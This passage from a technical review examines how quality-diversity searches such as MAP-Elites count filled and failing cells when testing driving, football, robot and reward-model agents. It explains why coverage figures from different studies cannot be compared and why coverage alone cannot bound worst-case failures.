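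Cells can also be too small, especially when the search runs few tests. A search that runs 5,000 tests on 250,000 cells may put nearly every test in a new cell. CMA-ME then ranks its candidates almost entirely by fitness, so it behaves much like an ordinary optimiser and may find many versions of one failure. MAP-Elites then keeps nearly every test and picks which ones to alter without regard to their fitness. Vassiliades and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the slow gaits their search found with nearly 17 million cells.

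Agents may also respond more abruptly than the benchmark functions do. If a pedestrian steps out a tenth of a second later, a car that would have stopped in time may hit them at 30 km/h. Such a jump crosses many cells on almost any grid, so coarse cells might hinder the search less than they do in linear projection. Random variation between runs, however, fills extra cells on a fine grid without the search finding anything new.

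The benchmarks also don't test failure coverage. With finer cells, a search would keep more near misses that might lead to a different kind of failure, but it would also use more of its budget altering tests that the agent passed easily. Only an experiment on agents can show which effect is larger.

Such an experiment could run two methods on two search grids and score every log on both grids. With ten runs of 5,000 tests for each combination of method and search grid, it would need 200,000 tests. Scoring the logs on a second grid would not require more tests. This is feasible in a fast simulator such as Lunar Lander, but it would take about 139 days on one machine in a driving simulator that needs a minute per test.

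## How published agent-testing studies counted their cells

Each of the four agent-testing studies below used one number of cells and did not vary it. Three appeared between 2021 and 2024, and the fourth in 2026. Only two report how many cells their searches filled.

### A lane-keeping car on up to 25 by 25 cells

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a car whose neural network steers from camera images. Their tool, DeepHyperion, uses MAP-Elites to alter two-lane roads in a driving simulator, and the car fails if it leaves its lane. The fitness depends on the car's greatest distance from the lane centre.

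To find descriptors, the four researchers rated 440 generated roads by eye for smoothness, complexity and range of directions. They then looked for measurements that matched these ratings, and the best had correlations of 0.58 to 0.66 with them. They also used two measurements of the driving itself, the car's average distance from the lane centre and the variation in its steering. The experiments used five pairs of descriptors, with a separate search for each pair.

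The map has no fixed size while the search runs. DeepHyperion multiplies each descriptor by a constant, rounds down to get a cell index, and extends the map when a test falls outside it. A test in cell (2, 3) followed by one in cell (5, 1) turns a map of one cell into a map of 12. For scoring, Zohdinasab and colleagues sorted the tests from every tool into an evaluation grid with up to 25 bands per descriptor:

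band = 25 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), rounded down

The minimum and maximum come from all runs of all tools, so no test can fall outside the grid. However, one extreme road from any tool widens every cell, as the crash at 159 km/h did in the earlier example.

The averages of 111.8 filled and 53.4 failing cells given earlier come from the map of the two driving measurements. On a full grid of 625 cells, they would mean a visited coverage of 17.9% and a failure coverage of 8.5%. These percentages are hard to judge because the budget was ten hours per run, not a fixed number of tests. The search found 183 failures and filled about 58 cells with passed tests only, so it must have run at least 241 tests. If it ran 300, it could have filled at most 300 cells, and it filled 37% of that number. If it ran 1,000, it could have filled all 625 cells, and it filled 18% of them.

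The number of failing cells depended heavily on the choice of descriptors. The averages for the five descriptor pairs ranged from 10.5 to 53.4, while the total number of failures ranged only from 140 to 213. The pair with the most failures (average distance from the centre and number of turns) did not have the most failing cells.

One of the driving measurements, average distance from the lane centre, is also close to the definition of failure. A car that leaves its lane tends to have a large average distance, so failures are likely to cluster at the high end of that descriptor. Cells at the low end may be impossible to fill with failures, however good the search is.

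The main tool compared with DeepHyperion was DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar roads, one that the car passes and one that it fails. DeepJanus found only 5.2 failures per run, and these occupied 5.1 cells on the map of the two driving measurements, nearly the most that 5.2 failures could fill. DeepHyperion had about 10 times as many failing cells and 35 times as many failures. Zohdinasab and colleagues report total failures to show that the size of the map did not cause DeepHyperion's advantage. The totals do show this, but they also count near-copies of the same failure.

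The spread of failures is the average distance from each failing cell to the failing cell furthest from it, where distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the two cells. DeepHyperion's failures were significantly more spread out than DeepJanus's on four of the five maps.

A nearly empty map can score higher on this measure than a full one. On a 25 by 25 grid, two failing cells in opposite corners are 48 cells apart, so the spread is 48. If all 625 cells contain failures, the spread is only about 36.5, because cells near the middle are at most about 24 cells from any other. Distances are measured in cells, so doubling the number of bands roughly doubles the spread of the same failures.

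Zohdinasab and colleagues also calculated, for each cell, the share of tests that the car failed. They marked a cell as likely to cause failure if the share was above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65%. With a 95% interval, a cell needs at least eight tests to qualify, even if the car fails all of them. Running eight tests in each of 625 cells would take 5,000 tests. Unlike failure coverage, this measure distinguishes a cell where the car nearly always fails from one where it failed once in 20 tests.

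### A football team and 160 ball positions

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) tests TiZero, a team of football players in a simulator. TiZero trained for 45 days and was then the strongest known system for the full 11-a-side game. The search method, MADRID, looks for starting positions from which TiZero plays badly. Each test places 20 players and the ball on the pitch and runs the game for 128 steps, or until someone scores, compared with 3,000 steps in a full game.

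The fitness is regret, measured against a reference team:

1. The reference team plays TiZero from the starting position. The result is 1 if the reference team scores, −1 if TiZero scores and 0 if nobody does.
2. TiZero plays a copy of itself from the same position, with the result scored in the same way.
3. The regret is the first result minus the second, so it lies between −2 and 2.
4. MADRID averages the regret over four repeats, because the simulator is random.

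The 51 reference teams are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. The descriptors are the ball's two coordinates. Each reference team has its own set of 160 equal cells covering these coordinates, so the whole archive has 51 × 160 = 8,160 cells.

Visited coverage is not very informative here because the tester decides where the ball starts. The tester could fill all 160 cells for a reference team with one test per cell, and random testing would fill them nearly as easily. The simulator draws the ball's coordinates uniformly from fixed ranges, so if the cells span the same ranges, the formula for random filling applies almost exactly. About 740 random starting positions would then fill 99% of the cells.

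Samvelyan and colleagues report the average regret over the cells instead. When every cell is filled, this equals the normalized QD-score without an offset. Their settings list an offset of −2 for pyribs, which adds 2 to the regret of each filled cell. With that offset, a full archive in which TiZero has zero regret in every cell has a normalized QD-score of 2 out of a possible 4, although its average regret is 0.

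The first of MADRID's two baselines drew starting positions at random and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, since TiZero is usually the stronger team. The second also drew positions at random but kept the one with the highest regret in each cell. It did about as well as MADRID at first, but fell behind later because it never altered the positions it had kept.

Keeping the best of many noisy results raises the average regret even if TiZero has no real weakness. Suppose each repeat from a position gives a regret of 1 with probability 1/4, −1 with probability 1/4, and 0 otherwise. The true regret is zero, but the average of four repeats is at least 0.5 about 14% of the time. If ten such positions compete for a cell, there is a 79% chance that the winner's recorded regret is at least 0.5. The comparison with the second baseline is fairer than the one with the first,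 because this kind of luck raises the regret in both archives. Rerunning the final elites would show how much of the regret is real.

The reference team did better than TiZero in about 90% of the positions that MADRID produced. If all 8,160 cells were filled, roughly 7,300 would have positive regret. One mistake by TiZero can fill the cells of all 51 reference teams for the same ball position, so these cells do not represent 7,300 separate weaknesses. One cell can also hide several weaknesses. Samvelyan and colleagues looked through the positions with the highest regret and described 11 kinds of mistake, such as passing to players who are offside, shooting into their own goal and hesitating before a shot. The ball's position does not separate these mistakes, so if two occur from the same part of the pitch against the same reference team, the archive keeps only one.

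The number of tests is also unclear. Samvelyan and colleagues ran 5,000 iterations with four CMA-ME searches in parallel, but do not say how many positions each search tried per iteration. With one position per iteration, the archive could have been at most 61% full, and with four it could have been full.

### Three small environments on 50 by 50 cells

Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 tests and counted cells on a 50 by 50 grid, repeating every experiment with ten random seeds. With two tests for each of the 2,500 cells, the budget does not limit coverage. They used total reward as fitness, to be minimised, and the following descriptors:

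| Environment | First descriptor | Second descriptor | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | horizontal position at first contact with the ground | vertical speed at that moment | crashing or leaving the screen |
| Bipedal Walker | distance to the goal, averaged over the run | angle of the body, averaged over the run | the body hits the ground |
| Taxi | actions taken to pick up the passenger | actions taken to drop the passenger off | an illegal action or a collision |

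The paper does not give the limits of the grids. This matters most for Taxi, where both descriptors are whole numbers. If each ran from 1 to 30, at most 30 of the 50 bands on each side could contain a test, and no search could fill more than 900 of the 2,500 cells.

The 189% gain in failing cells on Lunar Lander, mentioned earlier, means that MAP-Elites filled almost three times as many cells with failures as random testing did, but the paper does not give either count. MAP-Elites could fill at most 2,500 cells, so random testing filled at most 865 with failures. The gain could be from 10 cells to 29 or from 800 to 2,312, which would mean very different things to someone repairing the agent.

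MAP-Elites also found up to 206% more failures than random testing on this task. The numbers of failures and failing cells therefore grew by about the same factor, so a typical failure from MAP-Elites was no more likely to fill a new cell than one from random testing. MAP-Elites covered more kinds of failure, apparently because it found more failures overall.

Mazouni and colleagues also compared the final states of the failed runs, which let them check the result without a grid. They measured spread as the average distance from each state to its three nearest neighbours. On Lunar Lander, this spread was up to 30% lower for the quality-diversity methods than for random testing, even though the quality-diversity methods filled far more failing cells. They suggest that the spacecraft first touched the ground in many different places but later hit the same edge of the landscape. The descriptors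 record only the first contact, so these runs fill many cells although they end in much the same way.

This explanation may be right, but part of the drop could come from having more failures, because points lie closer together when more of them share the same region. If the number of points triples and they spread evenly over a region with d dimensions, the distance between neighbours shrinks by a factor of 3^(1/d), which is a fall of 42% in two dimensions, 31% in three and 17% in six. A drop of up to 30% is therefore possible even if the failures from MAP-Elites cover the same region as evenly as those from random testing. Comparing equally large random samples of failures from each method would remove this effect.

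The Taxi results suggest the same thing. MDPFuzz found 27% fewer failures than random testing, and its final failure states were up to 50% further apart. In two dimensions, having fewer points would alone increase the distance by about 17%, so MDPFuzz's failures were probably also more widely scattered.

They repeated the Bipedal Walker experiment with three other pairs of descriptors, chosen from measurements such as the force on the joints, how often the robot jumps, and the angle and speed of its hips. The agent, the number of cells and the budget stayed the same.

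| Result relative to random testing | Across the four descriptor pairs |
|---|---|
| Failures found by MAP-Elites | 11.5% to 30% more |
| Failures found by novelty search | from about 20% fewer to 90% more |
| Cells filled by MAP-Elites | about 8% more with two pairs, about the same with the other two |
| Cells filled with failures | no significant difference for MAP-Elites or novelty search |

Novelty search, which looks for unfamiliar behaviour and ignores fitness, could thus look like the best method or one of the worst, depending on the descriptors. MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing with every pair of descriptors, but had higher visited coverage with only some pairs. Changing the descriptors affected only the counting for random testing, but it also changed which tests novelty search and MAP-Elites ran, because both use the descriptors to decide which tests to build on.

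All runs in the 2024 study were deterministic, so each test always fell in the same cell and received the same verdict. *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a later journal article by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, adds runs with randomness and uses them to define descriptors that do not depend on the task. It finds that quality-diversity search improves the variety of failures without significantly reducing their number, whereas the 2024 study found a significant increase in the number.

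### Robot models on 100 by 100 cells

Zhao and colleagues' search, Q-DEG, tests robot models on ten simulated tasks in which an arm has to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. Each test environment is a list of 25 numbers that set the colours and the positions of objects, the camera and the light. Before running a new environment, the software corrects it if it no longer fits the instruction, for instance if a bowl that should be next to the plate is too far away.

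Q-DEG takes its descriptors from the model's activations at the start of a run, in the layer just before the model chooses its actions. These activations are a list of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, and Zhao and colleagues describe them as the model's first impression of the environment. Principal component analysis reduces the list to two numbers, which give the environment's position along the two directions in which the sample environments differ most. These two directions account for about half of the variance. Two environments in the same cell may therefore differ a lot along the remaining directions, and coverage would not measure that difference.

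Zhao and colleagues divide the plane of these two numbers into 100 by 100 equal cells but do not give its limits. Their evaluation budget of 3,200 robot runs, which they call rollouts, is enough for 800 environments at four rollouts each.

It is less clear how the 800 environments relate to the 10,000 cells. The published algorithm starts from the default setup of a single task, which suggests a separate archive for each of the ten tasks. To fit the principal components, a trial uses 32 sample environments per task and 320 in total, so one trial covers all ten tasks. The most natural reading is that ten archives share the 3,200 rollouts, but Zhao and colleagues do not say so outright. The ceilings for each reading are:

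| Reading | Environments per archive | Highest visited coverage | Highest QD-score | Highest normalized QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One archive for all tasks | 800 | 8% | 600 | 0.06 |
| Ten archives sharing 3,200 rollouts | 80 | 0.8% | 60 | 0.006 |
| Ten archives with 3,200 rollouts each | 800 | 8% | 600 | 0.06 |

Each QD-score is for a single archive and uses the earlier maximum of 0.75 per cell. That maximum holds because an environment scores 0 if the robot fails all four rollouts.

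At this resolution, coverage would mostly reflect the number of tests. If 800 environments were spread uniformly at random over the cells, they would fill about 769 of them, and 80 would fill about 79.7. Coverage would distinguish well between searches if the grid had about as many cells as there are tests, or roughly 28 by 28 for 800 environments and 9 by 9 for 80.

Real environments probably share cells more often than that. If each one fell in its own cell, the threshold there would still be zero when it arrived, and the search would rank environments by failure rate alone, like the optimiser that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison. Q-DEG found more varied environments than this optimiser, which suggests that many of its environments shared cells, although its restarts from stored environments could also have increased the variety.

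The rule for complete failure also affects which environments score well. Let p be the true probability that the robot fails in a given environment. The expected fitness after four rollouts is p − p⁴, because the rule removes a score of 1 whenever all four fail. The table also gives the probability that the rollouts include both a success and a failure, which is 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴:

| True failure rate | Expected fitness | Chance of at least one success and one failure |
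|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 34% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 88% |
| 75% | 0.43 | 68% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 34% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Expected fitness peaks in environments where the robot fails about 63% of the time, and it is about the same at a failure rate of 90% as at 25%. These values depend on the number of rollouts. With eight per environment, the peak would be at about 74%, and a cell could contribute up to 0.875.

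The QD-score can be a poor guide to danger. For one baseline, Zhao and colleagues drew environments evenly from the whole permitted range. The model π0-FAST failed so consistently in them that no environment in three trials had both a success and a failure. Under the rule, an archive of these environments would have a QD-score of zero, the same as for a robot that never fails.

Zhao and colleagues compare methods by how many environments have at least one success and one failure, and by how different the environments look, rather than by coverage or QD-score. To measure visual difference, they use an image model, DINOv2, to turn the first picture of each environment into a list of numbers, then average the distance between all pairs. Neither measure depends on the archive's cells, so both work for methods that have no archive. Q-DEG's environments looked more varied than those of the other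 methods on all three robot models. The count still depends on the number of rollouts. An environment with a failure rate of 5% has a 19% chance of being counted after four rollouts and a 34% chance after eight.

### Why the figures do not convert

| | Zohdinasab and colleagues | Samvelyan and colleagues | Mazouni and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | lane-keeping car | football team | lander, walker and taxi | three robot models |
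| Descriptors | road shape and driving style, in five pairs | starting position of the ball | the agent's behaviour, two measurements per task | two principal components of the model's activations |
| Cells | up to 25 × 25 | 160 for each of 51 reference teams | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 |
| Range | extremes over all tools | the pitch | not given | not given |
| Budget per run | 10 hours | 5,000 iterations, tests per iteration not given | 5,000 tests | 3,200 rollouts, or 800 environments |
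| Fitness | how far the car strays from the lane centre | regret, from −2 to 2 | total reward, minimised | failure rate, or 0 if all four rollouts fail |
| What fills a cell | any test; failing cells counted separately | any starting position | any test; failing cells counted separately | any environment |
| Main result | 53.4 failing cells against 5.1 for DeepJanus | higher average regret than both baselines | 189% more failing cells than random testing on Lunar Lander | more varied environments than both baselines |

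Failure coverage for the car is 8.5% (53.4 of 625 cells), assuming that the map has its full size. A reader would need more information to calculate it for the other three results. For Lunar Lander, this is the number of failing cells that random testing filled, and for the football study, the number of filled cells with positive regret. For the robot study, the reader would need to know how many cells had at least one failed rollout and whether each task has its own archive. A QD-score for the robots would also leave out environments in which every rollout failed, so it would not match one that includes them.

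Zohdinasab and colleagues and Mazouni and colleagues both published their code, so someone could rerun the experiments and record the missing counts and limits. Even then, the coverage percentages could not be converted into one another, because the studies share no descriptor. One per cent of the football grid is an area of the pitch, while one per cent of the robot grid is a region of a model's activations.

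Relative gains also depend on the cells, even though they have no units. On the 25-by-25 map, DeepHyperion had about ten times as many failing cells as DeepJanus. With a single cell, both tools would have one failing cell, a ratio of 1. On a grid so fine that no two failures shared a cell, the ratio would be 35, the same as for their total failures. DeepHyperion's tenfold lead therefore does not show that it is a better search than MAP-Elites, which had an almost threefold lead on Lunar Lander.

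Some studies assess failures without a grid, and their results also can't be compared directly with coverage figures. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) groups the agent's failed runs into clusters of similar trajectories and counts each cluster as one unique failure. It adds a cluster only if doing so improves a measure of cluster separation by at least 20%. Ten unique failures under this rule could fill ten cells or several hundred, depending on the grid. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, 2026) compares methods by the effort needed to find the first failure and the diversity of the tests, neither of which can be calculated from a coverage figure.

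Comparisons between methods within one study are more reliable, if the agent, the cells and the budget are the same. Readers can compare DeepHyperion with DeepJanus on one map, MADRID with its second baseline against the same reference teams, and MAP-Elites with random testing on Lunar Lander. They can also compare Q-DEG with the plain optimiser on the same robot model, using the two measures Zhao and colleagues chose.

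Scores from the same paper are not necessarily comparable, however. In the car study, the maps for different descriptor pairs have different cells, so 53.4 failing cells on one map and 10.5 on another do not mean that the first search found five times as many kinds of failure. Regret against a strong version of TiZero and regret against a simple bot measure different shortfalls. In the robot study, each model's activations have their own principal components, so a cell for π0-FAST has no counterpart for OpenVLA-OFT. If one model had twice the other's failure coverage, that would not show that it is less safe.

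## What a coverage figure says about failures not yet found

Suppose a search has found failures in 96% of an archive's cells and the developers have repaired them all. The worst remaining failure can still be more than 4% as severe as the worst one was before. Ibne Farabi Shihab and Fariya Afrin prove this in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* and work out which further conditions would limit the worst case.

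The experiments tested process reward models, which evaluate solutions to maths problems rather than act as agents. Such a model scores each step of a solution, and a fixed rule, such as taking the mean, combines the step scores into one score for the whole solution. Each test edits a correct solution so that its final answer is wrong. The model fails if it scores the wrong version higher than the correct one, and the severity is the size of the increase, from 0 to 1. The theorems apply to any archive with cells and severities, including one for a driving agent, but the measurements may not apply to agents, because an agent acts over many steps and each action affects what happens next.

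### Three ways to count a covered cell

Shihab and Afrin add a third measure to visited coverage and failure coverage. This measure, here called certified coverage, is the fraction of cells with a proven upper limit on severity after developers have repaired the model by training it on the failures found. A cell doesn't count just because the training included a failure from it, since other tests in the cell may still fail. A new search that finds no failures doesn't prove a limit either, because it tries only some of the possible tests.

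| Count | Requirement for a cell | What it shows about the worst possible test in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Visited coverage | the search has run a test there | at least as severe as that test, which may be harmless |
| Failure coverage | the search has found a failure there | at least as severe as that failure |
| Certified coverage | someone has proved a limit ε for every test there | at most ε |

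The number of cells a search visits can differ widely from the number in which it finds failures. In a first run on the model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search tried 45 edits on each of 67 solutions and sorted them into 25 cells. It visited about 18 cells per solution, but only 16 of the 3,015 edits were failures, and they fell into four cells. Shihab and Afrin did not certify any cell of a real model.

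### What certified coverage can limit

Let the severity of a cell be that of the worst test that could fall in it, whether or not a search has found that test. Suppose there are N cells, of which K have a proven limit of ε after repair, so that certified coverage is ρ = K/N. Among the other cells, let U be the highest severity before repair and ζ the largest increase that the repair causes. (Retraining changes the whole model, so it can make some cells worse.) The finite-cell theorem then gives three limits:

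- severity of the worst cell ≤ max(ε, U + ζ)
- average severity over all cells ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ)
- fraction of cells with severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ

Every certified cell has a severity of at most ε. Every other cell has at most its old severity plus the increase, and that sum cannot exceed U + ζ. Taking the maximum and the average gives the first two limits. Only uncertified cells can exceed ε, which gives the third.

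For example, suppose a driving archive has 100 cells, and 96 are certified to have a severity of at most 0.05. The other four could have any severity up to 1. The average severity is then at most 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.088, and at most four cells exceed 0.05. Certifying three more cells at the same level lowers the limit on the average to about 0.06, but the worst cell could still have a severity of 1.

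That limit can be reached. Suppose all 100 cells start with a severity of 1, and a perfect repair brings 99 of them down to 0 without affecting the last. Certified coverage is then 99%, but the worst severity is still 1. Because all the cells started equally bad, this happens whichever cell is left unrepaired. It can also happen with 999 of 1,000 cells. Therefore, no rule based on coverage alone can guarantee any reduction in the worst case until every cell is certified.

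The average also weights all cells equally. If the one uncertified cell accounts for 30% of real driving, the upper bound on average severity in real driving is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.335, although 99% of the cells are certified. Shihab and Afrin give a weighted version of the theorem for such cases.

Visited coverage cannot replace ρ in these formulas. A search may run one harmless test in each of the 100 cells and reach 100% visited coverage while every cell also contains an undiscovered crash of severity 1. Failure coverage gives only a lower bound on the share of cells that contain failures. If a search has found failures in 40% of the cells, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

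### A field where every severity is known

Shihab and Afrin built an artificial grid of 24 by 24 cells to show how far the worst case can lag behind coverage. They gave each cell a known severity, with a few smooth peaks and a little noise, and scaled the highest to 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid by moving one cell at a time. At each checkpoint, they set the severity of every visited cell to 0.0167 to simulate a successful repair and left the other cells unchanged.

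| Tests | Cells repaired | Worst remaining severity | Value if the worst case shrank with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.02 |

The last column shows a tempting but false rule, (1 − ρ) times the original maximum, plus the 0.0167 left by the repair. Between 500 and 1,000 tests, the search reached about 155 more cells without lowering the worst remaining severity. At 96% coverage, the average severity was at most about 0.04, but the worst cell still had a severity of 0.616. At 99.8%, one cell remained, with a severity of 0.149.

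Coverage grew almost as it would have with uniformly random tests, for which the earlier formula gives 29%, 58%, 82%, 97% and 99.9% at the first five checkpoints. This helps explain why the worst case fell slowly. At 96% coverage, about 23 cells were still empty. If they were a random selection, there was a 91% chance that at least one was in the most severe tenth of the grid.

Shihab and Afrin set the repaired values themselves, so the experiment checks the arithmetic but does not show that retraining works. It is also easier than real testing, because one test in a cell reveals everything about that cell. Even so, MAP-Elites needed more than 4,000 tests to reach every cell, while testing each cell once would have taken 576.

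### Empty cells in a real archive

In a larger run on the Qwen model, Shihab and Afrin tested 107 solutions with the same grid of five families of edit by five magnitudes. They compared MAP-Elites with other searches that had the same budget of 45 tests per solution:

| Search | Failure coverage | Failing cells |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 0.40 | 10 of 25 |
| Random | 0.48 | 12 of 25 |
| Exhaustive | 0.48 | 12 of 25 |
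| Search for the single worst failure | 0.12 | 3 of 25 |

At least 12 cells therefore contain failures, and MAP-Elites missed at least two of them. The smaller run with 67 solutions had a failure coverage of 0.16, or four cells, so at least eight of the 21 cells where it found no failure do contain one. The model was the same in both cases, so the lower coverage was due to the search.

The advantage of random and exhaustive search may not extend to larger grids. With 45 tests for 25 cells, an exhaustive search can try every cell and have 20 tests left over, but with 5,000 tests for 10,000 cells, it could try at most half of them. When Shihab and Afrin repeated the comparison on 54 of the solutions, random search lost its advantage and tied with MAP-Elites at 0.40, while exhaustive search again reached 0.48.

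A failure coverage of zero can mean that the measurement is broken. For the model Skywork-o1, the software could not read the scores and returned zero for every step. No edit could raise a score that was always zero, so the archive contained no failures. Shihab and Afrin excluded the result, but someone who saw only the coverage figure might have thought Skywork-o1 was the safest model in the study.

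### How the failure threshold changes coverage

Shihab and Afrin counted any increase in score as a failure, however small. By this definition, failure coverage was 100% on a second model, from the RLHFlow project, compared with 40% on Qwen. But the largest increase on Qwen was 0.294, nearly 60 times the largest on the RLHFlow model, 0.005.

Raising the threshold can only lower failure coverage or leave it unchanged. For RLHFlow, a threshold of 0.01 is enough to take it from 100% to zero. On Qwen, many of the failures are large enough to survive:

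| Increase must exceed | Qwen: solutions with a failure, out of 107 | RLHFlow: failing cells, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 |

The two models rank in the opposite order by normalized QD-score than by failure coverage at a threshold of zero. If severity is the fitness, RLHFlow's normalized score cannot exceed 0.005, because no cell has a severity above that. Qwen's is at least 0.294/25, or about 0.012, because its worst cell alone contributes that much.

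A threshold should at least exceed the numerical error of the measurement, and Shihab and Afrin recommend reporting results for several thresholds. A threshold that is too low causes the same problem with acting agents. If any contact counts as a crash, a car that touches a barrier at 1 km/h fills a failing cell just as one that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h does. A threshold that is too high can make an agent with many moderate failures look safe.

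### When a worst-case limit is possible

Limiting the worst case requires information about how severity varies between tests. Shihab and Afrin prove a limit under two conditions. Severity must change by at most L per unit of distance between two cases, which mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity. Every possible case must also lie within a distance r of one that the tester has audited. If no audited case has a severity above ε, then

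worst severity ≤ ε + L·r

Every possible case lies within r of an audited case with severity at most ε. Severity can rise by at most L·r over that distance, so no case can have severity above ε + L·r. If the audit measures severity with an error of up to ν, this limit rises by ν.

Suppose that a driving test varies only in when a pedestrian steps out during a ten-second window, and that severity is scored from 0 to 1. The tester tries 50 moments, 0.2 seconds apart, so every possible moment is within 0.1 seconds of a tested one. If severity changes by at most 2 per second and no test scores above 0.1, the worst case is at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. If the same 50 tests all fall in the first five seconds, the end of the window is at least five seconds from any of them. The same calculation then gives a bound of at least 10.1, which is useless because severity can't exceed 1.

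Shihab and Afrin also put numbers from the Qwen archive into the formula. They set a distance of 1 both between two families of edit and between the lowest and highest magnitudes within a family. With ε = 0.02 and L = 0.46, the result was 0.48 whether they audited the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells, and it fell to 0.02 only when they audited all 25. Auditing the middle magnitude of each family instead would take only five cells and put every cell within 0.5 of an audited one, which would lower the result to 0.02 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.25.

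They stress that none of these values is a proven limit, partly because L was only the steepest change they had observed. The distances were also between cells, not complete tests, so two edits in the same cell have a distance of zero even if they change different solutions in different ways.

For a simple driving problem, testers can prove that a whole region contains no failures. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) studies two cars travelling at 30 m/s, the first of which suddenly brakes. It divides the possible combinations of the gap between the cars and the second car's reaction time into 170 cells. The software simulates a run and widens its path to enclose every possible run from nearby starting points. If the widened path contains no collision, the whole region of starting points is safe. If the simulated run itself ends in a collision,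 the software has found a failure. Otherwise it splits the region and tries again.

The result is an upper limit on collision speed for each cell. In the cell for gaps of 40 to 41 m and reaction times of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the limit was 17.5 m/s. The average over all cells, weighted by how often each combination of gap and reaction time occurs, was 2.86 m/s. The limits are valid only if the software correctly estimated from its simulations how far nearby runs can diverge.

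### Why finer cells are not enough

Splitting cells can bring every possible case closer to an audited one, but only if the tester also fills the new cells. Suppose severity depends on only two descriptors, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the grid has 50 by 50 cells. If every cell contains an audited test, every case is within √2/50 (about 0.028) of an audited one. If severity changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the formula adds about 0.14 to ε.

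Suppose that 100 of the 2,500 cells are empty, so coverage is 96%. If the empty cells are scattered singly away from the edges, every case is within about 0.032 of an audited test, and the formula adds at most 0.16. If they form a 10 by 10 block, the middle of the block is at least 0.1 from any audited test, and the formula adds at least 0.5. Both archives have the same coverage, so we can't tell from coverage alone which limit applies.

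Real severity usually depends on more than two descriptors. The robot environments of Zhao and colleagues can differ in 25 numbers, so even a full grid on two descriptors would leave much of the variation unaudited. When people choose the descriptors by hand, the grid may also have no cell for a kind of failure that nobody thought of. Shihab and Afrin's grid, for example, has no cell for a new family of edits.

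The rate L is also hard to establish. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, notes that testing only some points cannot give an upper limit on L, since the steepest change in severity may lie between them. Tests can only give a lower limit, so an upper limit has to come from knowledge of the system.

There may be no finite rate, because a car that just misses a wall and one that just touches it can start from almost the same place. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied simulated walls and stops that abruptly set an object's speed to zero, and notes that no finite L applies at such a boundary. Random tests can also miss the boundary. If an event occurs once in 10,000 runs, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 independent runs all miss it.

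Some trained agents are extremely sensitive even without an obvious boundary. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) changed the starting angle of a simulated walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees. The runs diverged significantly after 50 steps, and the total reward varied widely. Agents trained with two of the three methods were stable on simpler tasks such as balancing a pole, so a useful limit on L is more plausible there. In *GIFT* (2026), by the same researchers, further training made walking agents trained with one method much more stable, but agents trained with another method improved less, and on one task not at all.

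Running more simulations in each cell also cannot prove that a cell contains no failures. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak, who divided the possible states of a controlled system into 100 by 100 cells and ran 5,000 simulations per cell to look for failures. They then tried to prove that the cells where they found no failures were safe, by calculating limits on what the neural network controller could do. For one controller, they found neither a failure nor a proof of safety for 3,868 cells, or 38.7%. Such a cell can be proved safe without further simulations if even the worst output in the controller's fixed range could not carry the system across the remaining clearance.

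### The chance of meeting a new kind of failure

A tester who cannot put a limit on the worst case may still be able to estimate how often new failures will appear in use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that the next session will show a new kind of failure. The limit builds on the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 30 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session is 3%.

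Their limit remains valid even if developers check it after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough, a practice that would undermine an ordinary confidence limit. They tried it on records of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

The basic method requires sessions drawn at random from the expected use of the system, whereas MAP-Elites builds on unusual tests. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a different choice of tests, but only if the tester knows how much more or less likely each test was to be chosen than to occur in real use, and if that ratio has a fixed upper limit. Running a separate random sample alongside the search would usually be simpler.

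Each cell can be treated as a kind of failure, so that a failure is new if it lands in a cell that has none yet. The probability of a new kind of failure then depends on the grid. Splitting cells can raise this probability but not lower it, because any failure that is new on the coarse grid is also new on the fine one. The probability also doesn't reflect severity, so a 1% chance of a new kind of failure could mean a 1% chance of a scratched bumper or of a fatal crash.

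## Measures without cells, and what to report

Several measures score a set of tests by the distances between them in descriptor space. These measures don't use cells, so two nearly identical crashes can't count as different just because a border falls between them. But each measure still has a setting for how far apart two tests must be to count as different, and changing that setting can reverse a ranking, just as changing the cell size can.

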